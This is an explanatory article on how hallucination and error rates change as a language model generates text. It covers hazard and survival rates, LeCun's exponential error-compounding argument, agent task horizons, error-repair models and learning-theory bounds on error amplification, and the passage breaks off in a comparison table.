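# How hallucination rates change as a language model writes: mathematical analyses, uncertainty measures and decoding methods

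## What does it mean for a hallucination rate to change during generation?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. The resulting text is usually fluent but sometimes contains hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or lack support in the source they should rest on. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, including any mistakes, false statements might become more frequent as an answer grows. Whether they do depends on how frequency is measured, since "hallucination rate" can refer to at least three different quantities.

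### How a model turns probabilities into text

A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. At every position the model assigns a probability to each of them, and this list is its next-token distribution. Multiplying the probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, by the chain rule:

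P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If the first token has probability 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.9 given both, the three-token text has probability 0.18.

The chain rule holds for any distribution over texts, however the texts were produced. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore give little weight to the popular idea that models make errors because they write word by word. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. The paper's argument is about why errors occur at all, and it leaves open whether an error already in the text makes another more likely.

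Decoding is the rule that turns the distributions into text. Krishnamurthy's example starts from "The dog chased" and allows three continuations, "cat", "ball" and "car", with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Sampling draws a word at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "ball" about one time in four, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, "cat".

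Temperature divides the scores before they are exponentiated. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities sharpen to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at these two settings, but those values do not follow from the scores.) As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice. The decoding rule adds the token it picks to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. No step in this loop erases a token. Changing the decoding rule can also change how often false statements appear, even when the model stays the same.

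### What counts as a hallucination

One can check a statement against the source the model received or against the world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019.

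Extrinsic hallucinations go beyond the source, but papers define them differently. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them as new assertions that the input does not support, such as a sentence about Europe's largest rainforest in a summary of an article about Paris. In *Mathematical Analysis of Hallucination Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Kiprono (2025) uses the term only for statements that conflict with verified external sources. A summary that adds a correct birth date missing from the article therefore contains an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

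The choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures", according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). If a model pads its longer summaries with true facts that aren't in the source, its hallucination rate rises with length under the first definition but stays flat under the second.

Counting also requires a unit, usually the claim, which is a single checkable statement. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. A search module looks up evidence for each claim in Wikipedia or on the web, and a verifier model labels the claim as supported or not supported. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision. Each claim has to follow from the original sentence and make sense on its own,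 with names in place of pronouns. Some sentences yield no claims. For example, the splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026) exclude advice such as "You should verify this".

Automatic splitting made few errors in one small check. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors read 410 automatically extracted claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and the splitter had missed three others. But even accurate splitters can divide the same text into different numbers of claims and so give it different scores, a problem that *DecMetrics* (2025) raises. For example, the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815 and died in Paris" is wrong only about where she died, which was London. The sentence is one-third false if it is split into birthplace, birth year and place of death, but half false if it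 is split into birth and death. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable only when the same splitter produced the claims.

### Three rates under one name

Number the claims of an answer in order. The hazard hₜ is the probability that claim t is wrong, given what the model has written so far. The survival probability S(n) is the chance that the first n claims are all correct:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − hₙ)

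Each hₜ in this product is the hazard given that no error has occurred before t. The product follows from the chain rule, so it holds whether or not errors are independent. The well-known argument that long answers are almost bound to fail also assumes independence and a constant hazard, which reduces the product to (1 − h)ⁿ.

Suppose a model writes a biography of ten claims at a constant hazard of 5%. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one error therefore rises from 5% for a one-claim answer to about 40% for the full biography, even though the tenth claim is no more likely to be false than the first. The expected share of false claims stays at 5%.

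Conversely, a real change during generation can leave the familiar rates almost unchanged. The table compares the constant hazard with two alternatives. In one, the hazard rises by one percentage point with each claim, as it might if the model stated its highest-confidence facts first (facts exhaustion). In the other, a first error raises the hazard of every later claim to 30% (error propagation).

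| Ten-claim biography | Chance of any error | Expected share of false claims | Error rate at claim 1 | Error rate at claim 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% hazard | 40.1% | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Hazard rises evenly from 0.5% to 9.5%, whatever came before | 40.4% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% hazard until the first error, 30% after it | 40.1% | 9.9% | 5% | 14.2% |

With facts exhaustion, the last claim is nineteen times as likely to be wrong as the first, but this increase is not visible in either whole-answer rate. Error propagation nearly doubles the share of false claims but cannot change the chance of any error, because it affects only claims made after a first error. Researchers therefore have to record errors by position to detect a change during generation, and also record whether an earlier claim was already wrong to find its cause.

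Developers mostly publish hallucination rates for whole answers. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* plots two such rates on one axis labeled "Hallucination Rate". For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims are incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contain at least one major incorrect claim. Its responses average 7.7 correct claims, which implies nearly nine claims in total. If each claim independently had a 12.7% chance of being incorrect, roughly 70% of responses of that length would contain an error. The reported 22% could be lower for at least two reasons. It counts only major errors, and errors may cluster in a few bad answers. The chart does not separate these two effects.

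OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same two measures and explains that a grading model with web access finds the errors. The launch announcement for the same model, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives only the answer-level results, in which 93.9% of answers were free of errors with web search and 88.0% without. It adds that error rates per claim are far lower because most responses contain many claims. If every answer contained ten claims with the same hazard, the 88.0% figure would imply a hazard of about 1.3% per claim.

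OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a "response-level hallucination rate" as the chance that a response contains any error. Its test conversations are ones that users had flagged for factual errors, so the absolute rates should be well above those of ordinary use. A difference between this rate and a per-claim rate is not evidence of a trend.

### Fit, uncertainty and truth

Checking claims is slow and needs evidence from outside the model, so much of the mathematical analysis uses quantities computed from probabilities instead. These quantities measure different things, but all are based on surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of surprise and a one-in-eight event has three.

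Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and is used to measure the model's uncertainty. For "cat", "ball" and "car" at temperature 1, it is 1.22 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely words. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 0.65 bits without changing what the model has learned.

Log loss is the model's average surprise at real text, and the first stage of training, pretraining, consists of lowering it. Suppose that in real text "The dog chased" continues with "cat" half the time, "ball" 40% of the time and "car" 10%. The model's surprise at the three words is 0.60, 2.04 and 3.34 bits, so its log loss here is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 2.04 + 0.1 × 3.34 = 1.45 bits. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still incur 1.36 bits, the entropy of the real continuations. The remaining 0.09 bits is the KL divergence, the extra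 surprise that comes from using the model's distribution q in place of the real one p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Log loss is therefore the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence, and better training can shrink only the second part.

Calibration compares confidence with results. Kalai and colleagues borrow the picture of a weather forecaster: among the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70%. The usual score is the expected calibration error, which Kiprono writes as follows, after sorting n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence:

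ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, conf is their average confidence and acc is the fraction that are correct. Say a model makes 60 claims at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then makes 40 claims at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. An inaccurate model can still have a calibration error of zero, for example if it is 50% confident in every claim and wrong on half of them.

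Low log loss does not imply truth either. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model that fits it perfectly will reproduce them as often as they appear. Averaging the loss over tokens also hides factual gaps. For example, a model might predict every token of a 200-token biography with certainty except the birthday, a single token for which it spreads probability evenly over 365 dates. The birthday adds 8.5 bits of loss, or 0.04 bits per token when averaged over the biography, but a sampled birthday will almost always be wrong.

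Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting the training text well can itself cause errors, even when that text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer those that its training data doesn't establish. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their bound applies to calibrated models. It does not apply to a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know", but such a program fits ordinary text very poorly.

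Low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model can be consistently wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten independent trials it always answered "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. Two possible answers have at most one bit of entropy, so the entropy was low even though every answer was wrong. The model likely miscounted because it receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

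High entropy can be a useful warning that an answer is false. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples would have flagged those dates, but it would have had much less disagreement to detect in the letter count. High entropy doesn't prove falsehood, however, since "cat" and "ball" are both reasonable things for a dog to chase, and a true answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy addresses the differences in wording by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

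## Does the chance of an error-free answer fall exponentially with length?

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models which write one token after another are bound to fail on long answers. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

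If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 1%), a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 500-token answer with probability 0.7%. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated that autoregressive models "are doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

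The 1% is only an illustration. Without web search, 88.0% of GPT-5.2's answers were error-free. If its answers averaged 300 tokens, e would be about 0.04%, and the chance of an error-free answer would halve roughly every 1,600 tokens instead of every 69.

### Which assumptions matter

The formula assumes that e is the same at every position, errors are independent, the model never repairs an error, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet these conditions. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

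Whether errors are independent matters less than the debate suggests. If every hazard hₜ in the survival product is at least e, the chance of no error is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, even if the errors depend on one another. The chance avoids exponential decay only if the hazard keeps falling. For example, if the hazard falls as c/t, the chance of no error shrinks only as a power of length, n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, making an answer ten times as long multiplies its chance of having no errors by about 0.79.

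Whether the assumption about repair holds depends on what counts as an error. LeCun's slide shows all possible texts as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it, and e is the chance of leaving the smaller tree. Once an answer has left, no continuation can make it correct, so repair is impossible by definition. A wrong word that the model can still correct therefore doesn't count towards e, and the share of wrong words in a text may greatly overstate e. For example, an answer that puts Ada Lovelace's birth in Paris and corrects this to London a sentence later has failed if every claim must be true, but not if only the final statement counts.

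### How far a given accuracy reaches

The same formula gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level. Write p = 1 − e for the accuracy of one step, which can be a token, a claim or a stage of a calculation. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this horizon under LeCun's assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy, extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. The model can then work about ten times as long before an error becomes more likely than not. In their own experiments, however, accuracy per step fell during long tasks.

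The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on length. A 10,000-token answer would be free of errors 90% of the time if e were about 0.001%. LeCun's conclusion follows only if training cannot make e small enough for the lengths people want. Learning theory addresses how training loss limits the growth of errors.

### Does measured success fall exponentially?

Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so the shape of the decay can be tested without knowing e. The largest body of relevant data comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). METR measures a task's length by the time a human needs for it, and its results concern completed work rather than true statements.

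Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per human minute fitted these data about as well as METR's own curve. A constant hazard fits the ratio of horizons less well. The 80% horizons in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

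In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^κ], in a reanalysis. The hazard is constant when κ = 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. The estimates of κ for AI agents clustered around 0.6. Agents did better than the exponential predicts on long tasks and worse on short ones.

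However, the curve can flatten even if the hazard never falls while an agent works. Suppose half of all questions have a constant hazard of 0.1% per token and the other half 1.9%, an average of 1%. At 100 tokens, 53% of answers are free of errors, compared with 37% if every question had a hazard of 1%. At 1,000 tokens, the figures are 18% and 0.004%. The overall curve flattens because nearly all the answers still free of errors are to the easier questions.

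Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. A Weibull curve with κ at or below 1 can always come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It can also come from tasks whose hazards rise. The same is true of METR's curves when they are shallow enough. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

Zhao also tested whether a step has a fixed error rate. The model Qwen3-8B carried out a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. Zhao ran 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment on the same model, the longer lists in the prompt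 caused most of the drop. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore be too low for the same steps in a longer task, which would make a horizon calculated from it too long.

### Key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to using one error rate for all tokens. They separate k key tokens, such as facts and logical operators, from the n − k others, which grammar and context largely determine:

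P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Uneven error rates do not by themselves make an error-free answer more likely. A 1,000-token answer with 20 key tokens at a 2% error rate and 980 others at 0.001% has a 0.98²⁰ × 0.99999⁹⁸⁰ = 66.1% chance of being error-free. A uniform error rate with the same average gives 66.4%. For any given average, the chance is highest when the rate is uniform, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal.

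The gain comes from k growing more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three cases. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of an error-free answer falls as a power of n. If k grows with the square root of n, the chance falls as a stretched exponential, e^(−c√n). If k stops growing, the chance levels off. The table shows these three cases and one in which k stays proportional to n, all starting from 20 key tokens per 1,000. In every column except the last, only key tokens can be wrong, so the chance of an error-free answer at 1,000 tokens is 66.8%.

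| Growth of k | Key tokens at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens | Error-free at 10,000 | Error-free at 100,000 | Error-free at 100,000, other tokens wrong 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 20, 200, 2,000 | 1.8% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Square root of n | 20, 63, 200 | 28.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Logarithm of n | 20, 27, 33 | 58.0% | 51.3% | 18.9% |
| Stops at 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 66.8% | 66.8% | 24.6% |

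The last column shows that even when k stops growing, a tiny constant error rate on the other tokens brings back exponential decay. To avoid this, that rate must also fall towards zero quickly enough as the text grows, and Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does.

They call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and have not fitted it to data. Some of their evidence suggests that k is not bounded. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context and describe this share as "small and stable", but a stable share makes k proportional to n. If 9% of tokens were key tokens, each with a 2% error rate, the chance of an error-free answer would halve every 381 tokens without levelling off. They also argue that k is bounded because one method compresses context by 99%, but the remaining 1% still grows with the text.

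The paper's references need checking before anyone relies on its figures. Its source for a striking result about small models is a "Technology Research Report" by "Venture Research", with no other publisher listed. The reference listed as "Gwern, 2023" appears to be a comment in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, which contains an argument but no measurements.

### Repair

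The comment's argument is still good. A model working through a problem can write a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of being wrong can fall as well as rise.

A chain with two states, "correct" and "in error", captures this. At each step a correct text goes wrong with probability e, and a text in error returns to being correct with probability r. If xₜ is the probability of being in error after step t, then

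xₜ₊₁ = (1 − xₜ) · e + xₜ · (1 − r)

Setting xₜ₊₁ equal to xₜ gives the long-run share of time in error, e/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 20%, this is 4.8%. A text that starts out correct has a 4.3% chance of being in error after ten steps, and this chance then rises only slightly, towards 4.8%. If errors are never repaired (r = 0), the share climbs to 100%, as in LeCun's argument.

The plateau and the exponential are consistent because the plateau describes whether a text is in error at a given step, while the exponential describes whether it has avoided error at every step so far. In this example, 63% of texts have been in error at least once by step 100, the same share as without repair. If only the final result of a calculation counts, the plateau is the relevant figure. But every sentence of a biography should be true, and a later correction does not erase a false one, so the exponential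 still applies.

The chain can also describe false claims that cluster, if its state records whether the latest claim was true. Suppose the hazard is 5% after a true claim and 30% after a false one, so that r = 70%. The share of false claims then rises from 5% to about 6.7% within a few claims and stays there. Error propagation therefore produces a lasting rise only if its effect persists, as in the earlier biography example, where the 30% hazard lasts for the rest of the answer after a first error and the share keeps rising towards 30%.

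Few measurements of e and r exist for ordinary text. Miranda proposes comparing the two-state chain with (1 − e)ⁿ on systems that include an automatic checker, but has not yet published results. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a similar chain by Liu and Meng, in which each step is a complete revision of an answer rather than a token. Its two rates are the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects and the share of right answers that it spoils.

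Repair also depends on whether anything signals the error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives separate recovery rates to syntax errors, which the software running the agent's commands catches, and to errors of meaning, which produce no error message. Suppose each kind has a 0.5% chance of starting at each step, and the agent has a 50% chance per step of recovering from a syntax error but only a 2% chance of recovering from an error of meaning. In the long run, it spends 0.8% of its time in syntax errors and about 20% in errors of meaning. A fluent false claim resembles an error of meaning because nothing in the text marks it as wrong.

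Adding a checker does not remove this problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that checks each step and tries again after a rejection. Suppose the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, the system allows R attempts per step, and at most a share α of the accepted results is wrong. All N steps are then correct with probability at least

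[(1 − ρᴿ) · (1 − α)]ᴺ

More attempts shrink ρᴿ but leave α unchanged. With 100 steps, a rejection rate ρ of one half, R = 12 attempts and α = 0.02%, the guaranteed chance of an error-free answer is 95.6%. With α = 1%, it is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, the original 37%, even with unlimited attempts. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a system that can repair an error after accepting it may do better.

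### Length or number of decisions

In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (May 2026) argue that the decline in reliability depends more on a task's structure than on its token count. They re-examine five papers that others cite as evidence of steep decay. In one, GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell from 59% for three-digit numbers to 4% for four-digit numbers, although the longer numbers add few tokens, because they add many intermediate products. In another, models did well on questions that needed a single fact, with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but accuracy fell sharply as the number of required facts grew.

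These cases support measuring length in decisions rather than tokens, but they do not show that accuracy falls slowly. If the number of products grows with the square of the number of digits, from 9 for three-digit numbers to 16 for four-digit numbers, a constant error rate per product would predict 39% accuracy on four-digit numbers. The measured accuracy was 4%. Some of the other evidence concerns the length of a model's input, whereas n in LeCun's formula is the length of its output.

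A constant error rate can also explain a result that Arbuzov and colleagues cite against exponential decay. DeepSeek-R1 kept at least 10% accuracy on problems with 130 operations, and they say any reasonable constant error rate would predict accuracy near zero. A rate of about 1.8% per operation predicts about 10%, since 0.982¹³⁰ is about 0.1.

According to the follow-up, reliability is still hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. This is usually true of long factual answers, because each new claim could be wrong. If the earlier biography, with its constant 5% hazard per claim, had a hundred claims instead of ten, it would be error-free only 0.6% of the time.

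## How much can training errors grow over a long sequence?

LeCun's argument takes the error rate e as given. Learning theory starts from the training loss and studies how far a model that predicts single tokens well can drift from real text over a whole answer. The known results range from no growth in error to growth with the square of the length, depending on the assumptions about the model and how errors are counted.

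### Exposure bias

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, but when it writes an answer, it predicts from its own earlier output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors "will quickly accumulate". For example, a model that has written that Ada Lovelace was born in Paris must continue from a sentence that no accurate biography contains.

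*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a small model for text and images to copy the next-token distributions of a larger one. On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens, the paper added up the KL divergence between the two models token by token, first with the reference response as context and then with the small model's own output. The gap between the two running totals widened with length. This suggests that the small model copies the larger one less well on its own text, but not that the copying gets worse as the response gets longer, because even a constant gap of 0.01 bits per token would add up to 1 bit after 100 tokens.

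### From loss per token to the frequency of errors

The simplest bound needs no measurements on the model's own text. Let P be the distribution of real texts of H tokens and Q the distribution of texts the model writes. By the chain rule, each text's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

log [P(x) / Q(x)] = Σₜ log [p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

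When we average over real texts, the left side becomes the KL divergence between whole texts, and each term on the right becomes the KL divergence at one position. The total is therefore the sum of the per-token divergences, which is H · k if they average k per token. Because we average only over real text, k is the avoidable part of the training log loss.

Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on frequencies. For any property A that a text can have, such as containing a false claim,

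|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P, Q) / 2) = √(H · k / 2)

The inequality uses natural logarithms, so its units are nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With k = 0.00001 nats and 1,000 tokens, the total is 0.01 nats and the limit is √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. If 10% of real texts contain a false claim, then between 3% and 17% of the model's texts do. The limit doubles when the text is four times as long. At 200,000 tokens it reaches 100 percentage points, so the model's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

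Exposure bias cannot violate this bound, because Q already describes text that the model generates from its own earlier output. If k is small enough, the model rarely produces contexts unlike those it was trained on.

Small independent errors can come close to the limit. Suppose real text consists of 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and the model gives heads a probability of 50.22% at every flip. This error raises the model's average loss by 0.00001 nats per flip. Texts with more than 501 heads are then 5.6 percentage points more common in the model's output than in real text. This difference grows with length even though the flips are independent, so such growth is not evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

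For rare factual errors, the limit is far higher than the actual error rate. The earlier model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has a loss of 5.9 nats on that one token. If one biography in 590 contains such a birthday, the average total per biography is again 0.01 nats and the limit is again 7 points, but the model gets the birthday wrong in at most 0.17% of biographies.

For ordinary text, nobody knows k. The log loss also includes the entropy of the text itself, and no one can measure that exactly.

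### Quadratic growth in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains programs to copy an expert's decisions, for example when steering a car in a racing game. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the decision is the next token. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound quadratically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Suppose a program disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over H steps,

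extra cost ≤ H² · ε

One factor of H comes from the chance of leaving the expert's path at some point, which is at most H · ε. The other comes from the mistakes that can follow, since a program that has left the path may get up to H steps wrong. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, the chance of leaving is at most 10% and there can be up to 100 mistakes, so the expected total is at most 10. If mistakes stayed isolated, the expected total would be 0.1. The share of answers that contain any error depends only on the first factor, so it grows at most linearly with H.

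The bound is tight up to a constant. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

H/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹] / (4ε) + 1/2

One example that produces this formula is a sequence that should repeat its first symbol forever. The model copies the previous symbol but flips it with probability ε, so after a flip every symbol is wrong until the next flip. With ε = 0.1%, this is the earlier two-state chain with equal error and repair rates (e = r = 0.1%). The model makes an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. The number of mistakes grows almost quadratically at first, and in the long run half of all symbols are wrong.

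Errors grow this fast only when mistakes are hard to recover from. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations its own decisions lead to, and suppose one wrong step adds at most u to the later cost if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most u · H · ε. With u = 5, the limit in the example falls from 10 mistakes to 0.5. To keep ε small, their algorithm DAgger runs the program, collects the expert's decision in each situation that arises, and trains the program on those decisions.

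For text, the expert would have to continue the model's flawed drafts. Ranzato and colleagues describe an easier method that mixes the model's words into the context but keeps the original text as the target. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", this method trains it to write "walk" again. They instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for whole texts, and got better results in summarization, translation and image captioning.

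### No growth when the model class contains the truth

The quadratic theorem takes the error ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies how small the error becomes when the program learns from N recorded sequences. Its main results assume no misspecification, meaning that some model in the class reproduces the expert exactly.

They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions. This is the sum, over all possible texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of each text's two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no texts. For a fair coin and a coin with a 60% chance of heads, it is 0.0101. The frequency of any property can differ between the two distributions by at most the square root of this distance. For the coins, that limit is 10.1 percentage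 points, and the actual difference in the frequency of heads is 10.

Unlike KL divergence, this distance has an upper limit, so prompts that make up a share ρ of all prompts contribute at most 2ρ to it, however badly the model handles them.

For a class of M models trained with log loss, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 · ln(M/δ) / N

The length H does not appear in the bound. With a million models, a million training texts and δ = 1%, the distance is at most 0.000037. The frequency of any property then differs by at most 0.6 percentage points, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

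Log loss achieves this because the losses on a text's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole text. Training on single tokens therefore fits the distribution of whole texts. The guarantee limits the chance of an error anywhere in the text instead of the chance at each step, which removes one factor of H. The other factor disappears only if the score of a whole text has a fixed maximum, as the share of false claims does. A limit on the number of false claims would still grow with length.

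The model must also use the same parameters at every position, as language models do. If each position had its own parameters, ln M would grow in proportion to H.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training student networks on recordings of expert networks. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between student and expert did not grow as the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In the only language task, which required a small transformer to close sequences of nested brackets, the gap grew with length. The student had the same architecture as its expert, so misspecification was not the cause. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer bracket sequences need a more complex model, which makes the effective M larger. The expert networks' weights grew with length, but this supports the explanation only indirectly.

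### When no model in the class is exact

A network of limited size almost certainly cannot reproduce the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, therefore compare the trained model with the best model in its class:

(squared distance of trained model) ≤ C · (squared distance of best model) + (an error that vanishes with more data)

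They prove that for log loss the amplification factor C can grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a class of only two models. In a version with 1,000 tokens, the correct text is all Bs for 0.001% of prompts and all As for the rest.

- Model 1 is right except on the rare prompts, where it gives B a probability of only 10% at each token. Its average loss is 0.023 nats per text.
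- Model 2 is right on the rare prompts, but on another 2.3% of prompts it starts with a B one time in five. Its average loss is 0.005 nats per text.

Training selects model 2, even though it makes a mistake in 0.46% of its texts, compared with 0.001% for model 1. But model 1 gets about 900 tokens wrong in each text with a mistake and model 2 only one, so model 2 has about half as many wrong tokens overall.

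A broader theorem shows that C can grow at least in proportion to H for any method that builds a model position by position, even one given the full true distribution. But the theorem has little bearing on language models. It uses a class of models with separate parameters at each position, and the best model's squared distance is only 2⁻ᴴ. For 100 tokens that is about 10⁻³⁰, and a squared distance 100 times larger would still be undetectable.

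Amplification can be avoided without changing the training data. A method called the ρ-estimator compares models with one another on whole texts and keeps C constant at any length. But for each candidate model, it has to search for the model that does best against it, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical.

### How a rare prompt can spoil common text

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the amplification in a model with a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to 1. Every token is a 0 or a 1. A rare prompt appears once in every H prompts on average, and its correct continuation is H ones in a row. After all other prompts, the correct tokens are fair coin flips.

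The model outputs a 1 with probability σ(θ) after the rare prompt and σ(θ/√H) after a common one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With θ = 0, it is exactly right on common prompts but fails on the rare one. The table compares θ = 0 with θ = 1 for texts of 10,000 tokens. The losses are averaged over all prompts and exclude the unavoidable entropy of the coin flips.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 after the rare prompt | 50% | 73.1% |
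| Probability of a 1 after a common prompt | 50% | 50.25% |
| Loss from the rare prompt (nats per text) | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Loss from common prompts (nats per text) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total loss (nats per text) | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Common texts with more than 5,012 ones | 40% | 60% |

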